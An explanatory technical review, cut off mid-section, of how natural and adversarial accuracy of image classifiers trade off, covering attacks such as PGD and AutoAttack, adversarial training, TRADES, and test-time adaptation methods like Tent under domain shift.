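# Natural and adversarial accuracy when a deployed vision model adapts to new domains

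## Natural accuracy, robust accuracy and adaptation to new domains

An image classifier is a model, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled pictures and then deploy it in a car, a hospital or a factory. The pictures it receives there may stop resembling the training set because, for example, snow falls, the hospital buys another scanner or dirt settles on the lens. Accuracy then usually drops. Domain adaptation methods try to restore accuracy by adjusting the model to the new pictures, often while it is in use and without labels for those pictures.

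An attacker can also make a deployed classifier output the wrong class by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a model's ability to withstand such changes is its adversarial robustness. Adapting a model to new pictures and hardening it against attack often change the same parameters, so improving one can worsen the other, and measuring this tradeoff requires a separate score for each.

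### Two accuracies and two errors

Natural accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Many papers call it clean accuracy. Robust accuracy, or adversarial accuracy, is the share that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as a stated limit allows. The matching errors are whatever is missing from 100%. With f(x) for the class that the model assigns to image x, y for the true class and ε for the limit on the change:

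natural error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so x itself is one of the permitted x′. If the model gets the original image wrong, that therefore counts as an error in both measures, so robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy.

Take 1,000 test images. The model classifies 850 correctly, so natural accuracy is 85% and natural error 15%. An attacker then works on those 850 and turns 350 of them into mistakes. The remaining 500 hold, which makes both robust accuracy and robust error 50%. That leaves the 35% of images that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can break. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this share the boundary error, because such images lie within ε of the decision boundary,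 the surface where the model's output switches from one class to another. They state the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error

which in the example reads 50% = 15% + 35%. Their proof concerns two classes, but the same count works for any number of classes if boundary error means "correct, but breakable within ε".

The identity only divides robust error into two parts, so it holds for every classifier and doesn't imply that natural and robust accuracy must conflict. Why they can conflict is a question for theory. The identity does help in interpreting results. Suppose adaptation raises the number of correctly classified images from 850 to 900, and an attacker can make the model misclassify all 50 of the new ones. Natural error falls to 10%, boundary error rises to 40%, and robust error stays at 50%. Attack success rate differs from robust error because its denominator includes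 only correctly classified images. Before adaptation, the attacker in the example succeeds on 350 of 850 such images, a success rate of 41%, although robust error is 50%.

### The perturbation budget and the attacks

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Most studies of image classifiers cap the change to each pixel separately, using the ℓ∞ norm. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 steps up or down. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031, others as 8. Robust accuracy cannot be interpreted without its budget, and it stops being a useful measure when the budget is too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can shift pixels by more than half their range can turn every image a uniform grey,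 so that no classifier can tell them apart.

Nobody can check every x′ inside the budget, so researchers run an attack and count the images that survive it. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the image plus a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss grows.
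3. Move every pixel one small step in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. The measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8. Its natural accuracy was 87.3%. A single gradient step left 56.1% of images correct, seven PGD steps left 50.0% and twenty left 45.8%. When the attacker had no access to the network and computed the seven steps on a separately trained copy, 64.2% stayed correct. Another attack might succeed where these failed, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

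PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute this to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss that attackers usually maximise. If a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to guide its search. Multiplying all the model's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

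AutoAttack runs four attacks on the model. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling doesn't affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' defence, and from 56.43% to 53.08% for a model by Zhang and colleagues. If two papers used different attacks, a gap of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one method is more robust than the other. AutoAttack also assumes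 that the model is fixed, which is no longer true once a deployed model updates itself.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence: training on images that someone has perturbed to make the model fail. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem,

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over training images. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the trainer takes a batch of labelled images, runs a few steps of PGD on each against the current parameters, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed copies, and goes on to the next batch. According to Zhang and colleagues, this typically takes more than ten times as long as natural training.

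Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy. The CIFAR-10 architecture that reached 87.3% natural accuracy after adversarial training reaches 95.2% when trained only on natural images. Network size matters too. Mądry's group found that very small networks trained against PGD gave the same class for every image, even though natural training could make them accurate.

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, splits the objective so that its user can choose the balance. In the notation of Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, the loss for one image is

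CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) stands for the model's full list of class probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the true label, and it rewards natural accuracy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they come apart, so the KL term penalises the model for changing its output when an attacker perturbs the image. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets how much that agreement counts. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with different weights and measured robust accuracy with PGD, at a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

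| β | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST natural | MNIST robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by about 24 points and reduced natural accuracy by about 10. On MNIST, natural accuracy fell by a quarter of a point, which the authors suggest is probably because the task is easier. The trade-off between the two accuracies therefore varies by dataset, even for one method.

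The KL term contains no label, so it can be computed on unlabelled images, and Zhang and colleagues note that extra unlabelled data could improve it. The cross-entropy term needs the label y, which is usually missing after deployment.

### Domain shift and the adaptation settings

A domain is a distribution of inputs. Training images come from the source domain, the images a model receives after deployment come from the target domain, and domain shift is the difference between the two. Most adaptation research concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes, p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x), but the relation between image and label stays the same, p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x). For example, a car photographed in fog looks different but is still a car. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) distinguishes covariate shift from other shifts such as label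 shift, in which the frequency of the classes changes, as when a clinic moves a diagnostic model to a region where the disease is more common.

Engineers who have labels from the target domain can use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adaptation research usually assumes they don't have these labels, and its settings differ in what else they allow. The table uses definitions from Maharana and colleagues and from *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024).

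| Setting | Source images during adaptation | Target images | Target labels | Target domains | Passes over target images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | yes, with labels | available during training | none | usually one | many |
| Source-free adaptation | none | the whole set, before evaluation | none | usually one | many |
| Test-time adaptation | none | batches, as they arrive | none | one | usually one |
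| Continual adaptation | none | batches, as they arrive | none | a sequence, with unmarked changes | one |

Unsupervised domain adaptation ends before deployment, and the model's parameters stay fixed after that. If the weather then changes to a condition that the target images didn't cover, the model cannot recover. Privacy rules or limited bandwidth may also make the source images unavailable where adaptation happens, which is the usual argument for adapting without them. Continual adaptation adds the condition that nobody resets the model between domains, so an update that helps in rain remains at night, along with any damage it did.

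The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. Maharana and colleagues mention continual methods that keep a small amount of source data, and some test-time methods also run offline, processing the entire target set before giving their final predictions. Under Xiao and Snoek's definition, these offline methods are source-free adaptation, even if the papers call them something else.

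### Corrupted images and the word "robustness"

Most experiments on test-time adaptation use artificial domain shifts. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a 1,000-class dataset. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. ImageNet-C papers often report a mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. A score of 62.2 therefore means that the model's error rate averaged 62.2% of AlexNet's, not that it got 62.2% of the images wrong.

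These papers use "robustness" to mean accuracy on corrupted images, while papers on attacks use it to mean accuracy under a worst-case perturbation. Corruptions come from a fixed procedure that does not depend on the model, and the score is an average over the results. An attacker instead picks, for each image, the change that hurts the model most. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that their benchmark excludes worst-case perturbations, and they report that an adversarial defence that others had already bypassed still helped considerably with common perturbations. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that networks can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

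A foggy image is a natural image of the target domain if nobody has altered it to fool the model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, whose images have corruptions such as fog, is therefore natural accuracy under domain shift. Measuring robust accuracy in the same domain would require attacking the foggy images.

### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest adaptation method leaves all trained parameters unchanged. Many vision networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal features on a common scale. For each feature channel, the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift b learned in training. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images. After deployment, it normally uses stored values that summarise the whole training set.

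Those stored values go stale when the domain changes. Fog lowers contrast, the features in the early layers move and shrink, and subtracting the old mean no longer centres them, so every later layer receives inputs on a scale it did not meet in training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replace the stored statistics with fresh ones:

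1. Collect a batch of n unlabelled target images and pass it through the network up to the first normalisation layer.
2. For each channel, compute the mean and variance of the features over all images and positions in the batch.
3. Normalise with these values in place of the stored ones, apply the old γ and b, and carry on to the next normalisation layer.

A handful of images gives unreliable statistics, so for small batches Schneider and colleagues blend the old values μ_s with the new ones μ_t:

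μ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

and they treat the variance likewise. The constant N works as if the training set had contributed N images to the batch. With N = 16 and a batch of 8, the old statistics get two thirds of the weight. With N = 0 they get none, and in that case a standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, needed about 8 images before adaptation beat leaving the model alone, and 16 to 32 for most of the benefit. With all the images of each corruption available, the procedure raised that network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%.

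When the statistics come from the current batch, the prediction for an image depends on the other images in that batch, which gives an attacker a new way to try to change the prediction.

### Tent and pseudo-labels

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and also train a small part of the model during deployment. Without labels they need some other quantity to minimise, and they take the entropy of the model's predictions,

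H = − Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Entropy measures indecision. With ten classes and equal probabilities it is 2.30; with the probability split evenly between two classes it is 0.69; with 90% on one class and 10% on another it is 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose it because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and because heavier corruption produced higher entropy. The procedure runs as follows:

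1. Before the first batch, discard the stored means and variances, and fix every parameter except the scales γ and shifts b of the normalisation layers. These make up less than 1% of the model.
2. Pass a batch of target images through the network, normalising with the batch's own statistics as above, and output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to each γ and b.
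4. Move each γ and b a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and take the next batch.

The update comes after the prediction, so in the online version each batch benefits only from the batches before it.

A model can trivially reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by putting all the probability on whichever class is already ahead. Restricting the update to γ and b leaves fewer parameters to update and also makes this harder, because the few parameters are shared across a whole batch. When Wang and colleagues let the procedure change all parameters, it never improved on the unadapted model. With the restriction, Tent cut the error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3% in an offline run, while recomputing the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%. But when they adapted a digit classifier from MNIST to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error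 from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Later methods keep the entropy objective but select images more strictly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), one of them, EATA, updates the model only on samples whose entropy is below a set threshold.

The main alternative is to use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions put in place of the missing true labels. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, the model predicts a class for each target image, then undergoes supervised training on the images whose predictions exceed a confidence threshold, as if those predictions were true labels. This gave 15.7% error on CIFAR-10-C, between the error rates of recomputed statistics and Tent.

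Both approaches train the model on its own output, so they can reinforce its mistakes. If the model labels a van in fog as a lorry with 95% confidence, the label passes the threshold, and the update makes the model more likely to label the next van a lorry. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation and list it as one of the two main hazards of continual adaptation, since early mistakes can compound over a long stream. The other is catastrophic forgetting, the gradual loss of what the model learned from the source data.

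Researchers designed all of these methods to restore natural accuracy, as Bianchettin and colleagues observe of test-time adaptation in general. Wang and colleagues suggested that test-time adaptation might one day help against attacks, but Tent itself uses no perturbed image x′, and neither do recomputed statistics or ordinary pseudo-labels. These methods target natural error and do not control how the update changes boundary error. Low entropy does not show that a model is robust. Multiplying a model's output scores by ten lowers its entropy but changes neither its decisions nor any image's distance from the decision boundary. By Croce and Hein's account of vanishing gradients, robust accuracy measured with a plain PGD attack could even be higher for the rescaled model, though the model would be no harder to fool.

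## Theory: why the two accuracies can pull apart

Tent and similar methods lower natural error without controlling boundary error, so robust accuracy can rise or fall while they run. Whether raising one accuracy must lower the other depends on the cause of the conflict, and researchers who report a trade-off may mean different things by it. The data may contain a conflict, so that no classifier scores high on both measures however many images it learns from. Alternatively, a classifier that scores high on both may exist, but the training set is too small to identify it. Or the training set may be large enough, but the training procedure still fails to find that classifier. More images help only if the training set is too small, and no training procedure helps if the conflict is in the data.

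### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that data can contain such a conflict. They built an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which each input is a list of numbers, or features:

- x₁, the strong feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1}, the weak features, each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

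With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 still has mean 0.1 toward the true class, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or 0.033, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that predicts the class from the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 toward the wrong class. This moves the mean of their average from 0.1 to −0.1, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, because it is either +1 or −1. The last row of the table shows the most accurate classifier possible on natural inputs, which weights each of the 901 features by how much evidence it carries.

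| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best natural combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues show that the same trade-off holds for every other classifier. If a classifier's natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an adversary with a budget of 2η or more is at most δ·p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so robust accuracy is at most 19% when natural accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when natural accuracy is 96%.

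The factor of 19 comes from counting the inputs whose strong feature points to −1. Among 1,000 inputs of class +1, there are about 50, and their weak features point to +1. Among 1,000 inputs of class −1, there are about 950, and an attacker who shifts their weak features by 0.2 gives those features exactly the distribution they have in class +1. The classifier then has no way to tell the 50 natural inputs from the 950 attacked ones. If it answers +1, it gets the 50 right and the 950 wrong, or 19 errors under attack for each correct answer on a natural input.

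The bound holds even with infinite training data, because it follows from the distribution rather than from a sample of it. For one kind of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training gives natural accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives p on both. Linear classifiers on MNIST showed a similar pattern, with the ordinary one putting weight even on weakly correlated pixels and the robust one giving no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation.

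### The same example in a new domain

The following illustration extends the paper and does not appear in it. Suppose that in a new domain the strong feature is right only 80% of the time and the weak features are unchanged. A deployed model that uses only the strong feature falls from 95% to 80% in both natural and robust accuracy. If engineers then adapt it for natural accuracy with labelled images from the new domain, it does better to use the average of the weak features. This switch raises natural accuracy from 80% to 99.87% and cuts robust accuracy from 80% to 0.13%. Adversarial retraining would return both to 80%.

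The shift also tightens the bound, since p/(1 − p) drops from 19 to 4:

| Natural accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy at most, source domain | Robust accuracy at most, new domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 96% | 76% | 16% |
| 99% | 19% | 4% |

A model that had 95% natural and robust accuracy in the source domain cannot reach 95% on both in the new domain, whatever the method of adaptation. Adaptation without labels may not collapse in this way, though. A model that starts out using only the strong feature would pseudo-label each image by that feature, so training on those labels would teach it nothing new. Its natural and robust accuracy would both stay at 80%.

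Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), extend the Tsipras model to a pre-trained classifier fine-tuned on labelled data for a new task. They start from equal weights on d weak features, let fine-tuning change k of the weights, and calculate that 99% accuracy requires a feature strength of η ≥ 2.33/√(k + d). By this formula, the more weights fine-tuning changes, the weaker the features can be while still giving 99% accuracy, and weaker features are easier to attack. The formula holds if the k changes bring in k new, independent features, but in their set-up the changes add weight to features already in use. Full fine-tuning then doubles every weight, which changes no decision and so cannot lower the required η.

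Their measurements are better evidence than the formula. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. They attacked it at intervals during fine-tuning, using PGD with a budget of 1/255. With four of the seven fine-tuning methods, natural accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy also rose at first, to about 25% around step 400, but then fell to about 10% while natural accuracy kept rising. This is consistent with the network first learning features that help both accuracies and then adding fragile ones. The experiment doesn't identify the features, so this explanation is an inference.

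### Two objectives in one update

Natural and robust accuracy can also conflict within a single training step. Take a model with two parameters. Let (1, 0) be the direction in which its natural loss falls fastest and (−0.6, 0.8) the direction in which its adversarial loss falls fastest. Both have length 1. For a small step, the gain on each objective is the dot product of the step with that objective's direction:

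| Step | Gain on natural loss | Gain on adversarial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural direction, (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Adversarial direction, (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Sum of the two, (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The summed step improves each objective by 0.4, while a step for that objective alone would improve it by 1. If the two directions were at right angles, the summed step would improve each by 1. If the trainer doubles the weight on the adversarial direction, similar to using a large β on the agreement term in TRADES, the step becomes (−0.2, 1.6). This raises the adversarial gain to 1.4 but increases natural loss by 0.2.

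Two objectives can have conflicting gradients even when one model satisfies both perfectly. For example, if the parameters are u and v and the losses are u² and (0.8v − 0.6u)², both losses are zero at u = v = 0. At u = −0.5, v = −1, the directions of fastest descent are still exactly the two in the table. Enough small summed steps would reach the shared optimum, but the conflict would slow progress, which matters for a deployed model that sees each target image once.

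Real networks show signs of this interference. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) trained networks on natural and perturbed ImageNet images together. Robust accuracy fell almost to zero when the two kinds of image shared all parameters, but not when each kind had a few parameters of its own.

### Are real image classes too close together?

In the Tsipras model, the conflict is unavoidable because the classes overlap. An attacked input of one class can be identical to a natural input of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes of real images overlap in this way. They call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives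 the smallest distances they found, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the usual budget, 2ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
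| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, once Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. They then prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r. It works as follows:

1. For a new image x, compute the distance from x to the nearest possible image of each class.
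2. Assign x to the class with the smallest distance.

In the CIFAR-10 figures, a natural cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move the image at most 0.031 from the cats and no closer than 0.181 to any other class. The image is still closest to the cats, so the answer is still "cat". Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

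Yang and colleagues' proof concerns every image a class could contain, but their measurements cover a finite sample, and they accept that the result doesn't establish perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. In the Tsipras example with 900 weak features, the chance that two inputs from opposite classes lie within 2 of each other in ℓ∞ distance is below one in 10⁶⁰, so a sample of 50,000 inputs would almost certainly appear separated by ten times the attacker's budget of 0.2. Yet no classifier for that distribution can be both accurate and robust. Wide spacing between samples is expected when there are many features, so it is weak evidence about the underlying distribution.

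Human vision provides a different argument against the view that the data force a tradeoff between the two accuracies. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers choose perturbations too small for a person to notice, so people are already accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human robustness shows that high accuracy under attack is possible, but not that a classifier can gain the last few points of natural accuracy without those features.

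### What a limited training set leaves open

Even if the ideal classifier exists, training has to find it from a finite set of images. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of natural training images and 83.5% of natural test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, it correctly classified about 93% of training images and 43.5% of test images. The network was both accurate and robust on the images it trained on, but less so on new ones. With ordinary training, natural accuracy was only 6 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

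Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed these differences. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised natural accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since changing the training procedure improved both on the same data, the conflict between them was not unavoidable at that level of accuracy. However, dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

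Raghunathan and colleagues explain how correct extra training data can raise natural error. They study linear regression without noise, in which the model picks the smallest parameters that fit its data exactly. Let the true parameters be (1, 0, 1) and the only training input (0, 0, 1):

1. The smallest parameters that fit are (0, 0, 1), with an error of 1 in the first parameter and none in the others.
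2. Add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two parameters must now sum to 1, and the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1).
3. The error in the first parameter has halved, but the second now has an error of 0.5.
4. Suppose natural inputs vary nine times as much (in variance) along the second feature as along the first. The average squared error then rises from 1 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5.

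Adversarial training similarly adds data, in the form of perturbed copies of the training images with correct labels. These copies constrain the model's outputs close to each training image, and the simplest function that satisfies the constraints may fit worse elsewhere. The error in the example disappears when there is enough varied data to determine all the parameters. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training reduces natural accuracy less as the labelled set grows.

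Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training raised natural accuracy when there were few labelled images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were more. Both observations could be correct. Raghunathan and colleagues cite simulations by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the loss of natural accuracy first grows with the size of the training set and then shrinks.

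Unlabelled images can supply part of what is missing. In robust self-training, the trainer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images, uses it to pseudo-label a large unlabelled set, and then trains a second model adversarially on both sets. For their linear problem, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's natural error is no higher than the first model's, and that its robust error equals its natural error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

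| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both accuracies for both methods. A variant without pseudo-labels, which used the unlabelled images only to make predictions stable under perturbation, reached 83.2% natural accuracy, so the pseudo-labels matter. They come from a model that is about 95% accurate on this kind of image. After a domain shift, that model makes more mistakes, so robust self-training may not improve both accuracies.

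*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the gap between natural and adversarial accuracy to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and its experiments emphasise the amount of training data. The experiments mainly use networks whose output provably cannot change by more than their input does. One can calculate a guaranteed minimum robust accuracy for such networks, so the finding does not depend on the choice of attack.

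### Robust features that fail in a new domain

In the extended Tsipras example, the attack-resistant feature was the one that became unreliable in the new domain. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a reason to expect this of some adversarially trained models. They distinguish core features, which determine the class, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. For example, ducks are usually photographed on water, so a blue background helps to identify them, but this cue is missing when a duck is photographed on grass.

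For a linear model with weights θ, Moayeri and colleagues show that adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with an additional penalty that grows with ε·‖θ‖_q. The norm q depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. Suppose a core and a spurious feature carry the same signal, and compare a weight of 1 on the core feature with weights of 0.5 on each:

- If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2), the penalty uses the Euclidean length of θ. Splitting the weight cuts that from 1 to 0.71.
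- If the budget limits the sum of the changes (ℓ1), the penalty uses the largest weight, and splitting cuts it from 1 to 0.5.
- If the budget limits each change separately (ℓ∞), the penalty uses the sum of the weights. This stays at 1, so splitting brings no benefit.

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the attacker must divide a fixed total among the features, so relying on more features, including spurious ones, helps the model resist attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, relying on a spurious feature helps only if that feature has a larger scale. If its scale is three times as large, a weight of 0.17 can replace a weight of 0.5, and the sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.67.

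Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-based data. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the background in place, accuracy fell in proportion to accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, it fell by more than that. To isolate the effect of the background, they compared accuracy on images with a background from the same class and images with a random one. One network, trained with an ℓ2 budget, lost 18.9% of its accuracy with the random background, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks depended on the background more than the ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The evidence is therefore mixed for the ℓ∞ budgets that most adaptation studies use.

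The result means that adversarial training before deployment can make some later domain shifts more damaging. If the background changes, an adversarially trained model may need more adaptation than an ordinary one, and the features it must discard may be those that made it robust to attack. In a further test, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour correlated with the class. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation, as long as the test images kept the tint.

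### The gap that remains without domain shift

More data and better training have narrowed the gap between natural and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, has 93.68% natural and 73.71% robust accuracy and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The next model reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its defence cut that to 73.10%.

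Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer with TRADES on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 95.76% natural and 74.97% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, by their own AutoAttack test. In a smaller version of the experiment, they varied only the share of generated images. Increasing it from zero to 90% raised natural accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and robust accuracy, under a 40-step PGD attack, from 56.9% to 73.8%. Much of the apparent trade-off on CIFAR-10 was therefore due to a shortage of data. The balance set by β also no longer mattered much. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered natural accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and left robust accuracy near 71%.

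The best natural accuracy of a robust model now slightly exceeds the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues list for ordinary training. The comparison favours the robust model, which had a newer architecture and far more training images. Its accuracy still falls by about 21 points under attack, and neither more data nor better training has yet removed that boundary error. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading RobustBench entry has 75.22% natural and 42.66% robust accuracy, a gap of nearly 33 points.

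## Measurements: what domain shift and ordinary adaptation do to both accuracies

A domain shift can lower both natural and adversarial accuracy before anyone updates the model, and adaptation then changes them again. Measurements on frozen models isolate the effect of the shift.

### Frozen models in a new domain

Robust accuracy can fall in a new domain for two reasons. The model may misclassify more images before any attack, or the attacker may be able to break a larger share of the images that the model still gets right. If s is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, then

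robust accuracy = natural accuracy × s

A model with 85% natural and 50% robust accuracy has an s of 59%. If fog lowers natural accuracy to 68% and s stays at 59%, robust accuracy falls to 40%, even though the model's correct answers are no easier to overturn than before. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether s has fallen, so it helps to know natural accuracy too.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust models on several domains and tested them on a domain held out of training. They measured both empirical robustness, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under an actual attack, and certified robustness, the share for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the perturbation budget. Both carried over to the unseen domain, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the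 result.

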